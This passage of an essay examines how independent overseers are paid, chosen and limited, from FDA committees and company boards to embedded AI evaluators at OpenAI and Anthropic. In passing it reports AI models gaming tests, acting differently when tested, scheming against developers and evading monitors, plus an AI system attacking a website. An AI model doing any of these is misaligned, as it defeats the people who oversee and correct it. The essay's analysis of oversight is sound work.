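But companies don't choose their advisers at random. A company would naturally invite a doctor who already admires its drug, and that doctor would probably have voted for the drug anyway. The estimates are also imprecise. The published p-values imply that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance, and the true figure for advisory boards could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. The study gives good reason to suspect exclusive ties, but it is weaker evidence that having several clients protects an expert from bias.

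Other researchers have found that members' conflicts of interest have little effect on committee decisions. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the consumer group Public Citizen examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some kinds of conflict and members' votes. The group concluded that excluding members with conflicts wouldn't have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also found little practical effect on outcomes. These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because one biased member doesn't change the result when a committee votes ten to two for a drug.

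Financial ties can also be less direct. Each FDA committee normally includes a patient representative and a consumer representative, who speak for the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form may be part of the reason, since the relevant section is vaguely titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form.

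Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. But the ties are troubling in a different way from a doctor's consulting fees, because these members are there to represent people outside the industry. A firm that wants a sympathetic public representative on a committee may not need to pay that person if it already funds the group they lead.

### Directors whom their colleagues shun

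Some pressure on overseers involves no money. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied directors of large American companies who had taken part in reforms that gave a board more control over management. Many of these directors also sat on other boards, where their colleagues could learn what they had done. Westphal and Khanna used surveys to ask how those colleagues then treated them.

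Researchers found "social distancing" of directors who had taken part in reforms. Colleagues left these directors out of informal meetings and paid less attention to their opinions. Directors treated this way were less likely to take part in similar reforms afterwards, without anyone having to threaten them or take away their seats.

This is again a correlation, and it relies on directors' own accounts of how colleagues treated them. Directors who push through reforms may be more abrasive than average, and colleagues may have avoided them for that reason. Still, the directors' later change in behaviour is what we would expect if the treatment hurt.

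A director who is shunned can also lose future work. In *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, Levit and Malenko (2014) built a mathematical model of directors who want seats on other boards. A reputation for standing up to managers helps a director get those seats if shareholders control most boards, but hurts if managers do. Directors' choices then reinforce the existing governance, whether it is strong or weak. The model explains how a director who owes nothing to the current chief executive could still avoid annoying chief executives in general.

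Fewer directors now sit on many boards than in the period Westphal and Khanna described. Chu and Davis (2016) report that more than 90 people sat on five or more major American boards in 1974, and at least 75 held five seats in 1994. By 2012 only one director sat on five boards in the S&P 500 index. A director whom one board shuns today has fewer other boards on which to face the same treatment. Shunning should be most effective in small professional circles where the same people keep meeting, and a specialised research field can easily be such a circle.

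### Which safeguards have causal evidence

Only the Gujarat reforms have evidence from a randomised experiment. That evidence supports taking control of the auditor's selection and pay away from the firm, and having someone else re-check the work. It doesn't give the same support to adopting only one of these changes. For example, Meta's trust for its Oversight Board resembles the central pool, but the experiment doesn't show what a pool achieves when the firm still helps choose the members.

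The evidence on appointment is weaker. Evidence from the 2002 exchange rules gives some reason to think that directors who join under a chief executive are more generous with pay because of how they were appointed. It doesn't show whether the obvious remedy, letting someone else choose the directors, would work. It also suggests that requiring more independent members may achieve little, or even backfire, if the chief executive still influences who is chosen.

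The evidence for rules against exclusive financial ties is only correlational. So is the evidence on social pressure, and Westphal and Khanna documented that problem without testing a remedy. Secret ballots or long fixed terms might protect members who dissent, but that is a guess.

A correlation can still justify a rule that has little downside. If a dozen qualified people could fill a seat, a firm loses almost nothing by passing over the two who work only for the company under review, but it loses much more if those two are the only people who understand the product.

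### The price in expertise

Defenders of looser conflict-of-interest rules often argue that the person who knows most about a new heart drug may have spent years testing it for the manufacturer, while someone with no ties may never have worked on anything similar. The FDA has long accepted some of this reasoning. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in the mid-2000s the agency regularly let advisory committee members with conflicts take part if the need for their services outweighed the risk. Congress capped the waivers for such members in 2007 but removed the caps in 2012.

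The objection is serious for AI, because many of the people who know the most advanced models well work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A board of complete outsiders might be honest and still miss the danger, in which case it would have failed without being co-opted.

But expertise and independence often conflict less than they seem to. The Gujarat reforms kept the same pool of auditors, with the same training, and changed who assigned, paid and checked them. On company boards, supervision tended to be closest when independent directors had joined before the chief executive, and those directors had also known the company for longer. Coles and colleagues tested whether inexperience explained why newer directors supervised less, and found no evidence that it did. A firm that says it can't find independent experts may be able to give its current experts more independence.

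Cutting financial ties doesn't make anyone neutral. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from money. A scientist who has spent a career arguing that a treatment works, or that it is dangerous, may find it very hard to change position, and so may a campaigner who joins an AI company's ethics board with firm views about the company. Excluding everyone with firm views would leave few people worth appointing, so it's probably better to choose people who disagree with each other.

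A common compromise is to let experts with ties answer the committee's questions but not vote. This is much better than losing their knowledge, but it only partly removes their influence. According to an FDA statement that Kanter and Mankowitz quote, a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". An expert who is the only person able to explain the data can steer the result without voting, so the committee needs at least one other member who knows enough to challenge them.

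## What overseers are allowed to see and publish

Paying and appointing overseers independently achieves little if the firm still decides what they see. In Gujarat, the engineers who re-checked the auditors' work could put a probe in the same chimney, but nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission. As a condition of access, the company can limit the scope and timing of a review, the documents and staff the reviewers consult, and what they publish. Under these limits, even an honest, expert reviewer may write an accurate but misleading report.

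Scope matters most when reviewers find nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the ten stages of a model's training has taught it to deceive its developers, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of them. Suppose also that reviewers always spot the fault if they examine the right stage. If they examine one stage and find it clean, the chance that the model is deceptive is still:

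(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18%

A clean report on nine of the ten stages would bring the chance down to about 2%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why "we found no problems" means little until readers know where the reviewers looked, and even less if the company picked the stage because it expected no problems there.

A company can also bring reviewers in late or hurry them. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, complained that its 2025 review of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models was rushed. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

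Even with enough time, evaluators who test only the finished model may test too late or miss risks. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and no test of the model alone can reveal that. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The paper concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

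Conversations with staff are harder to replace than documents, because an engineer can tell a reviewer things that may not be in the files, such as which test nobody trusts or which warning went unanswered. A firm that wants a mild report therefore has reason to send every question through one friendly contact.

A company can give overseers wide access and still undo the benefit by controlling what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies probably shared more on these terms than they would have if METR had been free to publish everything, but the terms also gave them a say in what the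 public learned.

Firms have honest reasons for some of these limits. A company that opens its files to outsiders may lose trade secrets, expose customers' data or make it easier for someone to steal a model. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a limit is there to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers and the Deployment Safety Board

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had one of the more open early arrangements. Its health division worked with the Royal Free hospitals in London on Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients with signs of kidney injury. The hospitals had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and the deal caused a public row. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid public figures, the Independent Reviewers, to examine the division's work. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament,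 chaired the panel.

DeepMind Health's review panel had its own budget and used some of it to hire a security firm to test DeepMind's systems. It published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much monopoly power over the health service, a criticism that a company would not want its advisers to publish.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said a panel built for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. That may have been true, but Google didn't replace it with a panel that had similar freedom. The reviewers could see a lot and publish what they thought, but they had no say over whether the unit they reviewed would continue.

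The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up jointly, had formal authority to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had. The company said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

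OpenAI's own directors didn't hear about the lapse from management either. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recounts that one of them learned of it by chance from an employee in a hallway, after a board meeting that had gone on for hours. The directors should have learned of it through formal reporting, because a safety board can't refuse a test it doesn't know about.

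### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Apollo later pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. After the attack, Anthropic said it would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, Altman promised OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

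The promised access was broad. A researcher at an AI company can search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask them why a test was dropped. An assessor with similar access could follow up a suspicion without first explaining it to the company.

Outside experts quickly tried to settle the details. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI said it wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound and whether staff had kept to the cases' conditions. The company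 would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

Overseers can reasonably give a company time to fix a problem before publishing it if publication would help an attacker. The delay also lets the company prepare its reply and describe the problem as solved on the day the public hears of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November:

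| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
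| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a public report |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, calling them credible partners, and notes that no one forced OpenAI to invite them. But he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented it as meeting commitments under an agreement with the White House and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September.

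Goodfire's role looks the least like oversight. It studies what happens inside a model, mainly for the company's staff, so Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This work may make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

METR's freedom to set priorities is more valuable, because METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But this freedom applies only within the chosen run, so METR could do excellent work and still miss a problem that arose in a different run.

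### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions before it began work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows, line by line, which decisions OpenAI has kept.

The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. That may be enough time to judge a selected set of tests, but it is not long to learn a company's systems and then find a fault nobody has pointed out. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they haven't settled the details. If OpenAI dislikes the first report, it can therefore offer Transluce worse terms for the second, much as a Gujarat factory could hire a different auditor. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings for this reason, but a binding agreement on the second assessment would have removed the incentive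 to do so.

Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from safety cases. They may run some tests of their own. This is far more than the public can see, but Transluce says it is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

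Transluce's staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because a refusal can hurt OpenAI's reputation when the public can read about it. It works less well for evidence that Transluce doesn't know to request.

OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with valuable models to protect needs this screening, but it could also use it to exclude a persistent critic, and "conflicts of interest" is vague enough to cover several motives. If OpenAI published how many people it turned down and why, misuse would be easier to spot.

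Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, while companies provide access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes an obvious source of bias. But an evaluator's reputation, and perhaps its donations, may come to depend on access to the leading companies, which decide whom to let in.

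Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers can at least learn if something important is missing, even if they can't judge it for themselves.

The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the team found that an unreleased model deceived its overseers and a released one didn't, it could publish only the result about the released model. Yet Apollo argued for embedding evaluators partly because of the danger from models in internal use. A short statement that a serious problem exists would reveal much less to competitors than details of an unreleased model,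 which OpenAI has a fair reason to keep private.

Transluce will give its complete report, including unpublished findings, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can reportedly halt a model's release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is much better than letting the managers under review make the final decision, but every stage of the appeal remains inside OpenAI's own structure, and the public depends on the committee to act on what it reads.

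### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Objections came within two days of the announcement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

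Apollo's terms let OpenAI follow those conversations closely. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Under the same terms, the director who heard about the India test in a hallway would have had to notify management before discussing it further. Employees may also be more cautious at a company that had dismissed researchers that autumn. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats those firings as a warning about self-regulation.

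Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a team ignored an alarm, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the alarm to publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, and an assessor should want to check such a claim anyway. But it makes claims about events that left no written record the hardest to publish. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

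Apollo won some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI used them, or something close to them, within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". The original plan covered four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests did not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would show it if they did. A close study of one part of training could provide evidence about the first claim,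 but very little about what models had done while OpenAI's staff were using them.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had meant to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced in November and not enough to assess Apollo's claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

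Chen's reply was about the first stage of access, so OpenAI could still widen it later. If it does, the dispute will look like a hard negotiation in public. But his complaint about Meinke's timing is weak. An evaluator has the most influence over its access before it finishes the work, and objecting publicly is one of the few ways it can apply pressure.

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but one of the assessors OpenAI chose says the pilot doesn't provide it. OpenAI has a better case for starting small, since a company can reasonably run a limited trial before giving outsiders broad access to its systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are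 not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a starting point for the missing standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every report followed the same format, readers could compare the access that different companies gave and see whose terms were getting worse.

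A shared minimum standard could also strengthen the evaluators' bargaining position. Like Gujarat's factories, AI companies could choose the least demanding evaluator, unless all the credible ones refused to work below the same standard. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so this works only if evaluators are willing to give up access that a rival might accept.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did, and METR's recent work offers some evidence of what an outside reviewer can say about Anthropic. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was right.

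METR disagreed with Anthropic about why the risk was low. It thought the main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A safety argument that relies on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

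METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's motive for leaving them out, someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, since describing what a monitor misses could teach people or models how to evade it.

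The episode is a strong argument for letting reviewers see more than they can publish. METR couldn't print the examples, but it could say which way they had moved its opinion, and that one sentence corrected much of the false impression. Transluce may be able to make similar statements about redacted evidence on released models, but it isn't free to publish results on internal-only models.

METR's criticism also counts in Anthropic's favour to some extent, because a company that wanted only praise would have chosen a more obliging reviewer or withheld the examples. NPR mentions another METR report, published in November, on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. That report worried people who fear that AI companies are close to automating their own research. Anthropic has thus let at least one outsider publish unwelcome conclusions. This is good evidence that METR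 is free to publish, but weaker evidence that evaluators at Anthropic have the same access to the company as its employees.

### Access backed by law

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can narrow the access it gives, as Apollo says OpenAI did, and the evaluator can only protest or leave. Illinois has begun to change this. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models, starting in 2028.

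A legal duty to undergo audits would strengthen auditors' bargaining position, because a developer that turned them all away would be breaking the law. The duty would also apply to companies that never volunteered for a pilot, which may be the ones that most need an audit. Requiring an audit every year would make it harder for a company to wait for a convenient moment.

Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but many were false when the factories chose and paid the auditors. If AI developers can choose their own auditors, the reports Illinois receives may be on time but unreliable. Auditors will also need the right to inspect internal models and interview staff privately. Otherwise, a company could comply just by handing over documents.

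OpenAI has a different objection to public oversight. According to Faisal, it says the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. The government may well lack that expertise and capacity, but it doesn't have to run the tests itself. It could give Apollo or METR a legal right to the records they now have to ask for.

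## Advisory boards whose advice the firm may ignore

A legal right to a company's records would help overseers find a problem, but it wouldn't oblige the company to fix it. An advisory board can't force the company to fix it either, so its members have to persuade managers or make managers worse off if they refuse.

An advisory board can rely on persuasion when managers lack information and want it. If a psychiatrist tells a chatbot company that its standard message to distressed teenagers will make them feel worse, the company may rewrite it the same day. When managers don't want the advice, the board needs some other source of pressure. A company that ignores a warning looks bad if the warning becomes public, and managers who foresee this may delay a product while they look for an answer. But asking for advice can also protect managers from criticism, even when the experts objected, because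 managers can truthfully say that they asked.

Whether managers follow unwelcome advice depends largely on whether outsiders can read it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a launch is worth $20 million to a company, and that ignoring its board's warning would cost $100 million if outsiders learned of the warning and acted on it. If the advice is confidential and the chance of this is 5%, the expected cost is $5 million and the launch is worth the risk. If a board with the same formal power publishes its advice and the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost is $40 million and the company does better to wait.

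A duty to reply also helps, because a company without one can ignore a recommendation without explaining why. If it must answer in writing by a deadline, someone senior has to make a decision and give reasons that others can check. The company may still reply politely and change nothing, so it matters whether a regulator, a customer or the firm's own staff will act on the reply. NASA's outside safety panel, for example, reports to Congress as well as to the agency. Members without such an audience can resign, as most of Axon's ethics board did in 2022.

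### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would discuss hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google had adopted those principles the year before, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. It planned for the council to meet four times in 2019 and said it would publish a summary of the discussions, but it did not promise to follow the council's advice.

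The members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. Two others were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

James's appointment drew the most opposition. She had opposed new legal protections for transgender people, and employees also objected to Heritage's positions on immigration and climate change. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition for her removal, accusing Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the welfare of the people its technology might harm. Acquisti withdrew within days. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google dissolved it, saying the council couldn't work as intended in the current environment.

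Republicans were then accusing Google of bias against conservatives, so giving James a seat without power looks like what Selznick called formal co-optation. Google may also have sincerely thought that a council on contested questions should include conservatives. The appointment might have pleased Republicans in Congress, but it infuriated Google's engineers.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, argued that unpaid members who met four times a year could not come to understand everything Google was doing with AI, whoever they were. The council also had no contract or money of its own to protect it. The employees had no formal say over the council, but Google needed them to keep working there, and they got their way in less than a week. The council never had the chance to give advice, so nobody knows whether its advice would have been good.

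### Aducanumab and the FDA's committees

The FDA's expert committees are advisory too, but they do most of their work in public. The agency normally publishes its briefing papers, broadcasts the meetings and records the votes, so anyone can see when it goes against a committee's advice. It went against that advice in 2021 with aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug.

Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. The company then analysed a larger set of data. In Study 302, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but in Study 301 the high dose had shown no benefit.

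An FDA committee considered the evidence in November 2020 and voted on four questions:

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, can Study 302 serve as the main proof that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

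The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a route called accelerated approval. This route is open to a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The marker here was amyloid. The FDA had not asked the committee about accelerated approval, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. Whoever writes an advisory board's questions can leave out the one that will decide the matter, and in this case the FDA could say that it had approved the drug on grounds the committee never voted on.

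Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned from the committee within days. Knopman had not voted, because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The resignations didn't reverse the approval, but other institutions could limit patients' access to the drug. Biogen had priced it at $56,000 a year. Several large American hospitals declined to offer it, and the European Union's regulator refused to approve it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen halved the price, sold very little, and announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug. By then, a congressional investigation had described the approval process as "rife with irregularities".

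The committee's vote may not have been decisive, since the hospitals and insurers could read the trial results for themselves. But it made refusal easier to defend, because Medicare could point to ten experts who had rejected the main evidence. The FDA's reliance on amyloid as a marker has since gained some support. Two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials. Aducanumab itself remains unproven, because Biogen ended the trial that might have settled whether it helps patients.

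Open disagreement of this kind is fairly common. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the Milbank Quarterly, found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023), in JAMA Health Forum, found a different pattern in votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they voted against. The studies used different samples and definitions, so their figures can't be directly combined. Still, the second result is encouraging for companies, because a drug has a reasonable chance of approval even after a negative vote.

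Neither percentage covers decisions on which the agency never sought advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The drop may have innocent causes, such as a larger share of straightforward applications. But an organisation that chooses when to consult its advisers can keep its rate of agreement with them high by not asking about decisions they would oppose.

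### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave up some of its freedom to ignore its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to the board against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, and the board chooses which appeals to hear. Meta has to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may reject, but it has to reply publicly within 60 days.

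The members are paid from a trust. Meta put $130 million into it in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't cut members' pay or dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling. But it chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members, and it decides whether to refill the trust. The board is therefore well protected from retaliation over a particular case, but less protected if Meta gradually loses interest.

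A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's power to order and its power to recommend. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had posted a video threatening his political opponents with violence, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to take the video down, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but the decision was Meta's, and it declined.

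The board has also struggled to get information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts an extra review before removal. Newspaper reports had revealed much that the company hadn't told the board. The board then studied the programme and made 32 recommendations in December 2022. Meta accepted 26 of them in full or in part.

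In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is an impressive share for non-binding advice, and Meta's duty to reply probably helped. But a clearer notice to users counts as much toward that figure as a change in how Meta treats heads of state. Meta may also have already planned some of the changes, and a board that wants a good record has a reason to recommend what it expects Meta to accept.

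The limits of the Oversight Board's influence became clear on 7 January 2025, when Meta announced its most important change to content policy in years without first asking the board for a formal opinion. Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct, and stop searching automatically for many less serious violations. It said its systems had been removing too much legitimate speech, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. This was a reasonable concern, and the board itself had often criticised wrongful removals.

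The board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. It was much more critical in April 2025, when it ruled on its first cases under the new rules. It said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing to show whether it had first examined the risks to human rights. It asked Meta to assess the effects of the changes, which stayed in force.

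The Oversight Board's binding rulings on a few dozen cases a year can't offset a Meta policy that governs billions of posts. The rulings help the people in those cases, and the board publishes its reasons, which journalists and courts can cite. In January 2026 the board took up its first case on Meta's power to ban users permanently, a step towards decisions with wider effects.

The board has also offered to do similar work for AI companies. Its funding and public reasoning would suit them well, but its method of ruling on individual cases would transfer less easily. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so fewer people would be able to complain about a harmful one than about a harmful post. A ruling on a single conversation also arrives after the company has released the model. The board might do more good if an AI company had to respond to its policy advice before a launch.

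### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI set up an advisory board in October 2025, with weaker terms than Meta's. Parents had sued the company that summer over the death of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT about suicide. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* describes eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They included David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies young people's use of social media, and Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, who uses computational methods to study mental health. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members, with no explanation for the change.

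According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The company adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". That is fair, but it also means the council can't block those decisions. OpenAI promised regular meetings and said it would share the results of the work. It did not promise to publish the council's recommendations or respond to them.

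OpenAI had already consulted several of the members informally while it developed parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and OpenAI credits them with making those messages more caring. Good advice on these details helped both the company, which wanted the controls to work, and the families using them.

Erotica was a harder test, because the experts and the company wanted different things. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he defiantly defended the decision against critics. He had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's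 own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, and the timing annoyed some of them.

The Journal reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays the council's two main warnings, that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to use the feature. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company kept working on the feature.

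Data supported the second warning. Engadget reports that OpenAI's age check was at one point misidentifying about 12% of underage users as adults. Those users could have opened the adult mode without trying to cheat. OpenAI did narrow the plan to text, with no erotic images, voice or video.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely, though it said it still planned to release it. It attributed the delay to a wish to concentrate on other products, as well as internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed, since its objections could have helped employees who shared them argue for a delay. But the faulty age check and the number of competing products might have caused the same delay without the council, and OpenAI didn't say that its advisers had persuaded it.

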